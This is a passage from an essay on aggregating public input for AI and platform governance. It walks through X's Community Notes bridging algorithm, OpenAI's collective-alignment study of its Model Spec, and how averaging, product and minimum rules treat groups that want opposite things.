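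Suppose contributors form two camps, with $f_u = 1$ and $f_u = -1$, and $\mu + i_u = 0.3$ for everyone. Each contributor rates a note 1 (helpful) or 0 (not helpful). If everyone in the first camp rates a note helpful and no one in the second does, the equation fits exactly with $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = 0.5$, and the note stays hidden. The result is the same if the first camp supplies 90% of the raters, even though a simple count would then show 90% approval. If 80% of each camp finds another note helpful, $i_n$ is 0.5 and X shows it.

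In this simplified case, $i_n$ is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.3, with each camp counting equally. The rule would therefore rank a note with 90% and 40% approval above one with 60% in both camps, although it would show neither. The rule requires support from both sides only because the threshold is so high that even a note one camp approves unanimously needs 40% approval from the other. The real algorithm also penalises large values, more heavily for $i_n$ than for $f_n$, which makes it more likely to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint than to the note's quality.

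X's version places everyone on a single dimension of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X uses only one to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, a note could win support from both ends of that dimension even if a group that differs in some other way, such as nationality, rejects it. Outsiders can check for this because X publishes its code and data. YouTube tested a similar feature but had not published its algorithm when *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) appeared.

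### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a full round of the process, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

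Each participant ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system used these disagreements to propose changes. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible.

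An average agreement rate of 80% can hide a badly served group. If 90% of participants agreed with the Spec 85% of the time and the other 10% agreed only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI reports agreement rates by section of the Spec, but a developer who follows maximin would also need them by group of participants.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement to future research. It acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that it may later offer several. In its account, OpenAI gives no formula for weighing one group against another and doesn't state whose comparisons train its models or how training treats people who disagree. It released the survey data, so others can apply their own aggregation rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. *Our approach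 to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which OpenAI is investing.

### When groups want opposite things

These systems work best when the groups already share a position that only needs to be found. Suppose two equally large groups vote on how a model should handle requests for offensive jokes.

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Average | Product | Minimum |
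|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should write them | 85% | 15% | 50% | 0.13 | 15% |
| The AI should refuse | 15% | 85% | 50% | 0.13 | 15% |
| The AI should be respectful | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 90% |

All three rules rank the third statement first and leave the other two tied. Hardly anyone objects to respect, but people who agree on the word may disagree about whether a respectful model writes the joke. More general statements win approval more easily but settle fewer disagreements, so a constitution made of them leaves the conflict for the model to resolve when it interprets them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model, and that choosing those trade-offs will need much more human input.

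A consensus statement can still help a divided group by recording what its members accept and where they differ. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a discussion without sharing all of its views. Such a statement is enough for a report to a committee, but not for a model that must decide whether to write a joke that the group disagrees about.

Requiring broad agreement also favours existing behaviour. X can leave a disputed note hidden, but a language model has to respond to the request in some way. If neither of the first two statements passes, the model keeps behaving as it was previously trained to, and the group that prefers that behaviour gets the result it wants without winning a vote.
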